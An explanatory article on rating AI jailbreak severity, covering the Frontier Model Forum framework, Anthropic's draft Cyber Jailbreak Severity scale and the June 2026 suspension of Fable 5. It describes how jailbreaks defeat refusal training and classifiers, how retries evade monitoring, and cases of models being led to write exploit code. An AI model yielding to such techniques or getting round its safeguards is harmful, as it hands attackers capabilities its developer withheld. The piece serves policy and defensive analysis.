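# The Frontier Model Forum's severity ratings for AI jailbreaks

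## What is an AI jailbreak, and why rate its severity?

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by six large AI developers, released the first version of a framework for rating how serious an AI jailbreak is. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that bypasses its safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, described the framework as a rating system in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The grade depends on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy.

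Four months earlier, Anthropic, a Forum member that makes the Claude models, had published its own draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, along with an account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. The two scales are separate, so Anthropic's July post is not evidence of what the Forum's framework contains. It is still a good guide to the problem because it explains in some detail what a developer tries to block and why.

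### The safeguards a jailbreak gets past

A model trained on a large part of the public internet learns a good deal of chemistry, biology and computer security, some of which would help an attacker. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on how its member companies protect their most advanced models, gives two reasons why filtering the training data is not enough to prevent this. The same material supports vaccine research and network defence, so removing all of it would make the model much less useful to legitimate users. A dangerous capability can also emerge from a combination of harmless sources, such as general chemistry and optimisation techniques from an unrelated field. Some developers have tried to make a finished model unlearn particular knowledge, but a modest amount of further training may bring it back. Developers therefore mostly leave the knowledge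 in the model and put controls around it.

The first of these controls is refusal training. Developers train the model further on examples of requests it should turn down, or reward it for turning them down, until it declines them by itself. The Forum's report treats it as an open question whether developers can make this training robust.

Safety classifiers come next. These are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Some are language models that follow written instructions, while others are much simpler statistical probes that look for warning signs in the main model's internal activity.

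Access controls limit who may use a model and for what. A developer may verify users' identities, reserve some abilities for approved customers, or release a model in stages. Developers can also review traffic that has already gone through, which can expose an attacker whom the classifiers missed. Anthropic lists this "offline monitoring" among Fable 5's safeguards.

Developers combine these controls because each has known weaknesses, and the mix varies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model with stronger refusal training might need fewer restrictions on access. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, use a different mix because they can't monitor use on other people's computers or cut off users by closing their accounts.

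A jailbreak consists of words, so it works most directly on refusal training and classifiers. If a model has both, the jailbreak usually has to defeat both at once, by getting the model to answer without the question or the answer triggering the classifier. A prompt doesn't change whose name is on the account, and it leaves a record. Attackers can get around identity checks and usage reviews too, for instance with a false identity or with requests that look innocent. Still, a report that the model answered doesn't show whether an attacker could have kept asking. Developers test their controls both individually and together, because controls that work well alone can fail in combination.

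Some things people call jailbreaks have little to do with this. One popular example is getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it before a conversation begins. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes the prompts itself.

### Dual use and the safety margin

Harmful requests in computer security often look the same as harmless ones, which makes it harder to say what counts as a jailbreak. A company that wants to repair its software needs to find the flaws in it, and so does a criminal who wants to break in. Such work is dual use, meaning it can serve harmless or harmful purposes, and Anthropic says that all security capabilities are dual use to some extent. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, do much of what criminal hackers do. The difference is who is asking and whose permission they have,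 and a classifier that sees only the text of a request can rarely establish either.

Anthropic's answer in July 2026 was to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories and to treat each differently.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block every request |
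| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

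The scheme's first category includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software to test it. Anthropic still prohibits them, reasoning that they help attackers far more than defenders and often appear in real attacks. This is a judgement about the balance of benefit, and reasonable people could draw the line elsewhere.

The other is that finding software flaws appears in two categories, and which one applies depends on what other models can do, not on the request itself. If many available models can find a given flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that someone fixes it. If no other model can, Anthropic wants to keep the ability from attackers. The same request can therefore change categories when a competitor releases a better model, because the release raises the baseline used in severity ratings, which is the tools and information an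 attacker already has.

A classifier cannot tell the categories apart perfectly, so its developer has to choose which mistakes to prefer. Out of caution, Anthropic blocks requests that are probably fine but don't look very clearly safe, and calls this band the safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also turns away more honest users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

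In an invented example, 10,000 security questions arrive in a day, and 100 of them come from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier stops 90 of the attackers and blocks 50 harmless questions. With a wide margin, it stops 99 attackers and blocks 900 harmless questions. The wide margin therefore blocks about 94 more harmless questions for each additional attacker it stops. Whether that is justified depends almost entirely on what those nine additional attackers could have done with the help.

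A developer can look very safe if its models refuse nearly everything, so a fair test has to count both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques.

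Because of this margin, the classifier blocks some harmless questions on purpose. A trick that gets one of them answered has technically bypassed a safeguard, even though Anthropic would have preferred to allow the answer. A trick that gets working ransomware out of the same model has bypassed the same safeguard, so the two would be equal in a simple count of bypasses.

### Success rate and severity

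People most commonly describe a jailbreak, or a model's resistance to jailbreaks, by how often an attack works. For example, the security company Gray Swan tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of breaking each model within one attempt. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance is 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% on chemical weapons. These percentages are useful for comparing defences, but they don't rank breaks by what the attacker obtains.

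Severity is how much harm a jailbreak could enable. It can differ greatly from the jailbreak's success rate, as two hypothetical cases show.

In the first case, someone discovers a phrasing that gets the model to drop its refusal 100% of the time. The model then explains how a well-known type of software flaw arises, at about the level of an undergraduate textbook, so an attacker learns nothing they couldn't find in a library.

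In the second, a different phrasing fails nine times out of ten, but when it works, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers and writes a working attack on it, which only a handful of specialists could have done. This jailbreak would rank far below the other one in a table of success rates, but an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 65% after ten tries, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44. A person could send 44 prompts in an afternoon, and a script could send them in a few minutes.

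A jailbreak's reliability still affects its severity. Each failed attempt gives monitoring another chance to detect the attacker, so a jailbreak that needs 44 tries is riskier to use than one that needs a single try. The kind of failure also matters. Suppose a jailbreak works once in ten tries. If the nine failures are refusals, the attacker knows at once to try again. If they are plausible attacks that do not work, somebody has to pick out the one that does, which may take the expertise the attacker lacked. Anthropic makes this point in its draft, where a high rate of false leads lowers the capability gain, which is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools and information already allow. A sensible severity rating will therefore take some account of reliability, but the success rate alone is not enough to determine severity.

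The distinction matters in practice because the people who find jailbreaks and the people who must fix them do not always agree on how bad one is. In August 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and co-authors, argued that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set the timetable for any fix alone, and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, so he has good contacts inside the companies. Outsiders presumably fare worse. A shared scale would give both sides the same questions to argue about, though it would not end the disputes.

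Governments have a similar difficulty, because an official who learns that somebody has jailbroken a leading model cannot tell from the word "jailbroken" alone whether it is the textbook case or the server case. Anthropic said it drafted a scale so that developers and governments could discuss the risk from a particular jailbreak in consistent terms. It had a recent reason to want this, since it had just returned Fable 5 to service after a suspension in June.

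### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, according to the dated list in its *Publications*. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Membership* page lists these six companies as its current members. Each has a seat on the board, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Google's seat belongs to an executive of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. No Chinese developer is a member, and neither is the developer of the Grok models.

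To join the Forum, a company must show it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum is not a regulator, and its funding comes from the companies whose models its framework would cover. This gives it access to people who deal with jailbreaks every day, but it is also a reason to look carefully at any rating a member assigns to a flaw in its own product.

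The Forum describes three core mandates: identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing research, and helping government, academia, civil society and industry share information. A severity scale fits best under the first, though it is also relevant to the third.

A jailbreak's severity also bears on how the members decide whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) records that every member has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Under these frameworks, the developer typically first tests whether the model has abilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A jailbreak bypasses the safeguards that made it acceptable to release a model with dangerous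 abilities. A minor jailbreak doesn't change the developer's judgement, but a severe one may mean that the developer has to assess the remaining risk again.

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies were sharing jailbreaks before they had a scale for rating their severity. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement for them to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which its *FMF Information Sharing* page defines as abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, the companies had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and repositories of jailbreaks. But in the draft it published that July, Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak was.

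## What events led the labs to want a common scale?

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the public lost access to Anthropic's newest model for 19 days. Anthropic announced its plan for a common scale on the day the government lifted its restrictions.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a restricted version of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic introduced the first such model, Claude Mythos, in April and offered access only through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let companies find and fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 US technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft.

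On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to everyone else. A severe enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone the abilities Anthropic was reserving for those partners.

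Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that week and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

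Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

Accounts differ on whom the order barred from using the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick required a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans in the country. Anthropic also cut off those Americans because it could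 not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19, so reports of a "two-week" standoff understate both periods.

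### How serious was the jailbreak?

On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon researchers' technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

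This addition matters because Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development, among other things. Press reports made the jailbreak sound much worse. The law firm Mayer Brown summarised them in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describing access to "unrestricted cybersecurity capabilities", such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and producing working exploits. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

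Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. It tried the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so a foreign attacker cut off from Fable 5 could have used that model to get the same help.

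Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but not that the technique could never have produced anything worse. Anthropic answered that the technique reached only one borderline behaviour inside the safety margin. A flaw is also easier to find when somebody already knows it is there, and Anthropic did not say how much direction it gave the weaker models.

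Anthropic also argued more generally that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to produce, and relies on monitoring to catch the rest.

The government had a reasonable case, though officials made it piecemeal and often through unnamed sources. It starts from Anthropic's own warnings about the underlying model. If a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, then a company that learns of a flaw in them should arguably have to show that the flaw is minor before it keeps selling access. Wrongly suspending Fable 5 would deprive customers of a product for some weeks, while wrongly leaving it online might give attackers a tool that its own developer had called too dangerous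 for the public.

Other evidence suggested that the safeguards might fail. On the day of the release, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that the team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack in which the model used software tools. It is unclear whether this influenced the order.

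Three days later, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that nobody had shown it a narrower jailbreak that was worrying and led to a harmful result. Its statement and Davies's can both be true, since an answer can be malicious but offer no more than other models would provide. But Davies was describing a jailbreak that was still getting broader, and an official could reasonably worry about how broad it would become.

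Two further charges are harder to assess. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

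On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the particular jailbreak that Amazon reported. Anthropic named the models it had compared, so others can check the comparison, while the government published nothing similar. The government's better argument was about what might come next, but on its own that argument would justify suspending any model of this class after any jailbreak.

Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Each blocked request goes from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the new classifier inconvenienced honest users and took almost no capability away from attackers.

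### From the White House talks to the Forum

After the order, Anthropic sent senior researchers to Washington for nearly a week of meetings. By 18 June the two sides were discussing how to judge jailbreaks in general, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). They wanted a common set of benchmarks that would also guide government intervention. These would cover how far a jailbreak had bypassed the safeguards, what capabilities it exposed and what practical consequences it had.

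On 30 June Anthropic said it had begun drafting a severity framework with Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak, and with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It invited other developers to join. The proposal's four criteria covered what an attacker gains from a jailbreak and how quickly it could become a real-world problem. Unlike the list in the White House talks, the proposal had no separate criterion for how far a jailbreak bypassed the safeguards. This difference would have mattered in June, because Amazon's technique had certainly got past a safeguard but, by Anthropic's account, an attacker would have gained nothing from it.

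It is unclear what became of the White House benchmarks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August the administration went over a framework for evaluating AI models with several developers but would not release it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the benchmark for deciding whether a model has advanced cyber capabilities is classified. The framework assesses whole models, so it doesn't serve as a scale for jailbreaks.

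Anthropic published a fuller draft of its scale in July and asked for criticism. In August, Gleave and co-authors complained that developers were still grading reports by "opaque rubrics" and urged them to share their criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's framework followed in November.

No public record shows whether the work passed from the Glasswing partners to the Forum, or how. Neither of Anthropic's posts about the scale mentions the Forum. The circumstantial evidence for a link is fairly good, since the four companies that Anthropic named as drafters, including itself, are all among the Forum's six members. The three factors that Ferreira lists for the Forum's framework (capability gains, scope and ease of deployment) also resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria. But two groups working on the same problem could easily arrive at similar criteria. The Forum may have revised Anthropic's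 draft or written its own with some of the same people involved.

The other members had their own reasons to want a scale. OpenAI had just been through government reviews of one of its models, a process it called unsustainable. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, according to S&P Global (2026). Any developer with a model as strong as Mythos could expect someone to jailbreak it eventually, and would then want an accepted way to show that the jailbreak was minor.

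### Would a shared scale have prevented the suspension?

A common scale probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, although it could have improved the argument. Whether other models can produce the same results as a jailbroken one is a question of fact. With an agreed scale, Amazon's researchers could have made that comparison before reporting, and Jassy could have given Bessent a provisional grade along with the news. Officials who disagreed would have had to say which part of the grade they rejected. Instead, Anthropic had to argue the point about its own product by phone on the day of the deadline.

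The answer would have been clear under the July draft, because a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest grade whatever its other features. But Anthropic published that rule a few weeks after the dispute, and it favours the position Anthropic had taken. The government might well have rejected it, or insisted on counting what the technique could do beyond the examples in the report.

A larger difficulty is that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, not the severity of a jailbreak, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. He did not explain which military uses he meant, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Kessler later said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation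 of the risks of disseminating the model. A low grade for one jailbreak would not have addressed a concern about the model as a whole. It also would not have helped with the legal question of whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export, which both Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay treated as doubtful.

Anthropic and the administration were already on poor terms. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National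 Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted the controls before Amazon had found any jailbreak.

The suspension ended when Lutnick withdrew the controls, while the severity scale was still a proposal. He cited his department's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented". By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

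Even if both sides had accepted the same grade, someone would still have had to decide what grade justifies withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people can use. That is a political judgement, and Anthropic did not claim that the decision should be its own. It said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A severity scale could supply some of those facts, but Congress would have to create the process.

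## How did Anthropic's July draft score a jailbreak?

Anthropic released its draft in early July 2026, just after Fable 5 came back into service. The scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only help with cyberattacks, not other dangers such as chemical weapons. Its levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends the scale to be exponential, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, and 125 times as serious if it means five.

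### The four axes

A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic had outlined the same four on 30 June, with examples of what would score low or high.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far beyond existing tools does the jailbreak take an attacker? | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
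| Breadth | On how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

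Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real-world problem. Risk analysts similarly estimate how bad an event would be separately from how often it will happen. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises AI research for neglecting this distinction, because many papers treat a model's success on a hacking task as direct evidence of risk. Such a test identifies a hazard and gives some information about its frequency, but estimating risk also requires analysing the consequences.

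Raters score capability gain against a baseline of existing tools. Anthropic's examples include scanners, which look for known flaws, fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until something breaks, public collections of exploits, and weaker AI models. The score runs from 0 to 4, and a high score requires output that is useful to experts, not only to novices. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a press account, describes a slightly broader test, in which a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task needs. This matters because novices far outnumber experts. A jailbreak that made thousands of novices moderately competent might do more damage than one that saved a few experts a week's work.

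Breadth measures how many kinds of work a jailbreak unlocks, so the number of potential victims doesn't affect it. A technique that works on one vulnerability scores 0 even if half the world's companies run the vulnerable software. Breadth matters partly because an attack often takes several steps, such as getting into a network, gaining an administrator's powers and moving to other machines. A jailbreak that helps with one step leaves the attacker to manage the others, while a broader one is more likely to cover them all. Anthropic therefore expects narrow jailbreaks to be of low to moderate severity, even when they unlock something harmful, and worries most about universal ones.

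Anthropic rates ease of weaponization for an attacker who already knows the technique. This rating concerns expertise in using language models, so Anthropic keeps it separate from capability gain, which concerns expertise in attacking computers. An experienced hacker may not know how to get past a safety classifier, and a hobbyist who is very good at that may be unable to tell a working exploit from a broken one. With a single score for "skill required", a jailbreak that takes great skill to operate but produces expert attacks could score the same as one that anybody can operate but that produces very little.

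Capability gain and ease of weaponization aren't completely separate. Ease of weaponization also rises when the model does more of the work, so a high rate of false leads, which lowers the capability gain, may well lower the ease of weaponization score too.

Discoverability has at least one step between its extremes, which Mitchell describes as techniques that standard red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) can find. A score of zero is more awkward, because Anthropic gives it either when a jailbreak takes months of specialist work to find or when a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it. If the institute kept the technique confidential, the draft's wording would allow a zero, even though another skilled team could presumably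 find something similar about as quickly and might not report it.

Resilient Cyber's newsletter essay *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that none of the axes covers what the jailbroken model can reach and do. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in a model that can change a company's live systems without approval. The axes also don't cover whether anyone is already using the jailbreak, although in June Anthropic illustrated the most severe class with one that somebody was already using to devastate power grids or banks.

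### From four scores to one level

The procedure has four steps:

1. The rater scores capability gain. If the score is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops.
2. Otherwise the rater scores the other three axes and adds up all four scores.
3. A table converts the sum into a provisional level.
4. The rater may raise that level if it seems to understate the real-world risk, but may not lower it.

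Press accounts of the draft do not give the cutoff sums between levels. Mitchell reports only that the highest sums fall in CJS-4, and gives one of Anthropic's examples from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an old attack on databases, is CJS-0 because any beginner's tutorial contains it.

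A prompt that produces textbook material, as in the tutorial example, may be public, work at the first attempt and need no skill, so it could score very high on ease of weaponization and discoverability. Without the stopping rule, those points would raise the jailbreak's rating above zero even though it gave attackers nothing.

Anthropic lists three reasons a rater may raise a level and says there may be others. The first is that the jailbreak produced an output serious enough to require a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The second is that the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model, so a fix is unlikely soon. The third is that the jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a materially worse risk.

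### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with a real vulnerability. Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep logs of what they do. The conference paper *Log4shell* describes how a flaw that became known in December 2021 allowed a specially written piece of text to make Log4j contact an outside server and run code from it. Anyone who could get such text into a log could potentially take over the machine.

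In the draft's appendix, Anthropic describes three hypothetical versions of a case in which a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find it, so the capability gain is real and the jailbreak receives a higher rating. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore 0, the scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each version, and Anthropic explains that "the level changes because the baseline moved".

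This is the right way to measure what a jailbreak adds. If attackers can already get something elsewhere, blocking it in one model protects hardly anyone. But a CJS level needs a date, because it can become wrong even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same.

New AI models can change the baseline within months. The Frontier Model Forum warned in February 2026 that an advanced cyber capability may later become common defensive practice. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April, as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. By September the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is also strong at this. In an analysis for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in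 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Suppose a jailbreak of Fable 5 produced a complete exploit in July, and GLM-5.3 could build the same exploit in September. The July jailbreak might have scored 4 for capability gain, while an identical one in October might score 0 or 1. The world would be more dangerous in October because anyone can download GLM-5.3, even though each jailbreak would be rated lower. A government would therefore be wrong to read falling CJS levels as a sign of growing safety.

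Another question with GLM-5.3 is whether the baseline should include a model that an attacker has to jailbreak first. Anthropic's June wording, "existing widely available tools (including other, weaker AI models)", could mean either the model as its developer offers it or the model with its safeguards defeated. These readings set very different baselines. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts.

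Leaving jailbroken rival models out of the baseline means assuming that a serious attacker would not spend $300, which is hard to believe. Including them measures the attacker's gain more accurately, but it also means that the least careful developer's model lowers the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model as proof that their own jailbreak added nothing. Including jailbroken rivals is probably still correct for rating a single jailbreak, but it would make the scale a poor way to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

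### Does it make sense to add the scores?

The axis scores are ordinal, meaning they rank jailbreaks but don't measure the distance between them. A jailbreak that scores 4 for breadth is broader than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as broad. Adding the scores gives a point of discoverability the same weight as a point of capability gain, so a jailbreak that does little harm can match the total of a more harmful one if it is easier to find.

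Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, so the highest possible sum is 16. Jailbreak A is a prompt that is widely available online and works the first time on a wide range of tasks, but only saves a novice some reading. It scores 1 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 4 for ease of weaponization and 4 for discoverability, or 12 in total. Jailbreak B gets the model to produce expert-level attacks on one type of flaw, but it needs a skilled user and many retries, and only a trusted reporter knows about it. It scores 4, 1, 1 and 0 in the same order, or 6 in total. If those sums fall in different levels, A officially counts as several times more serious than B, even though most people who worry about AI and cyberattacks would worry more about B.

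Adding the points can reasonably be defended if the scale is logarithmic, because adding points is then the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. If each point on any axis doubled the risk, a jailbreak's risk would be proportional to 2 raised to the power of its total score, and levels of equal width would rise exponentially in seriousness, as Anthropic wants. With levels four points wide, for example, each would be 16 times as serious as the one below. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests it had something like this in mind.

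But the defence only works if a point multiplies the risk by the same amount on every axis. If each point doubles the risk, A in the example would be 2⁶, or 64, times as risky as B. Going from saving a novice some reading to doing an expert's work would multiply the risk by only eight, while going from a confidential technique to a public one would multiply it by sixteen. Those ratios might be right for some jailbreaks, though it would be surprising if they were right in general.

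If the rating is meant for triage, it could reasonably put A first while B stays secret, because people can use A today. But if the reporter publishes B, its discoverability immediately rises from 0 to 4 and its sum from 6 to 10. B's original rating therefore depended on the reporter keeping it secret as well as on the jailbreak itself.

Public techniques are common enough for this to matter. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the bug bounty company 0DIN found 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its release day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. Any of them that were already public would get full marks for discoverability, whether they produced a working exploit or a paragraph from a textbook.

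The stopping rule partly addresses these problems. It makes a capability gain of 0 cancel the other scores, as it would if the scores were multiplied. But the rule applies only at 0. A jailbreak with full marks for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but its sum is 13 out of a possible 16 if its capability gain is 1. A one-point disagreement about capability gain, the axis that depends most on the baseline, could therefore move a jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to somewhere near the top.

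A simple fix would be to cap the level at the capability gain score. Jailbreak A could then be no higher than CJS-1, however famous it became, and B's level would not change. But a universal jailbreak with a modest capability gain would also stay at CJS-1 even if thousands of people had it, which may be too low.

### A level that can only rise

The power to raise a level does help with jailbreak B. Anthropic's first reason for raising one is that a narrow or unreliable technique has produced a very serious output, and adding up the scores rates such cases too low. A rater who noticed that B had produced a critical vulnerability in widely used software could raise it to CJS-4.

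Raters can't lower A's rating, because its sum sets a floor. The override can therefore correct only the ratings that are too low, which biases the ratings upward. For example, suppose the sum puts 10 of every 100 jailbreaks one level too low and another 10 one level too high. These errors cancel out on average, but if raters correct all the low ratings, the average ends up a tenth of a level too high. Careful raters make the bias worse, because they catch more of the low ratings.

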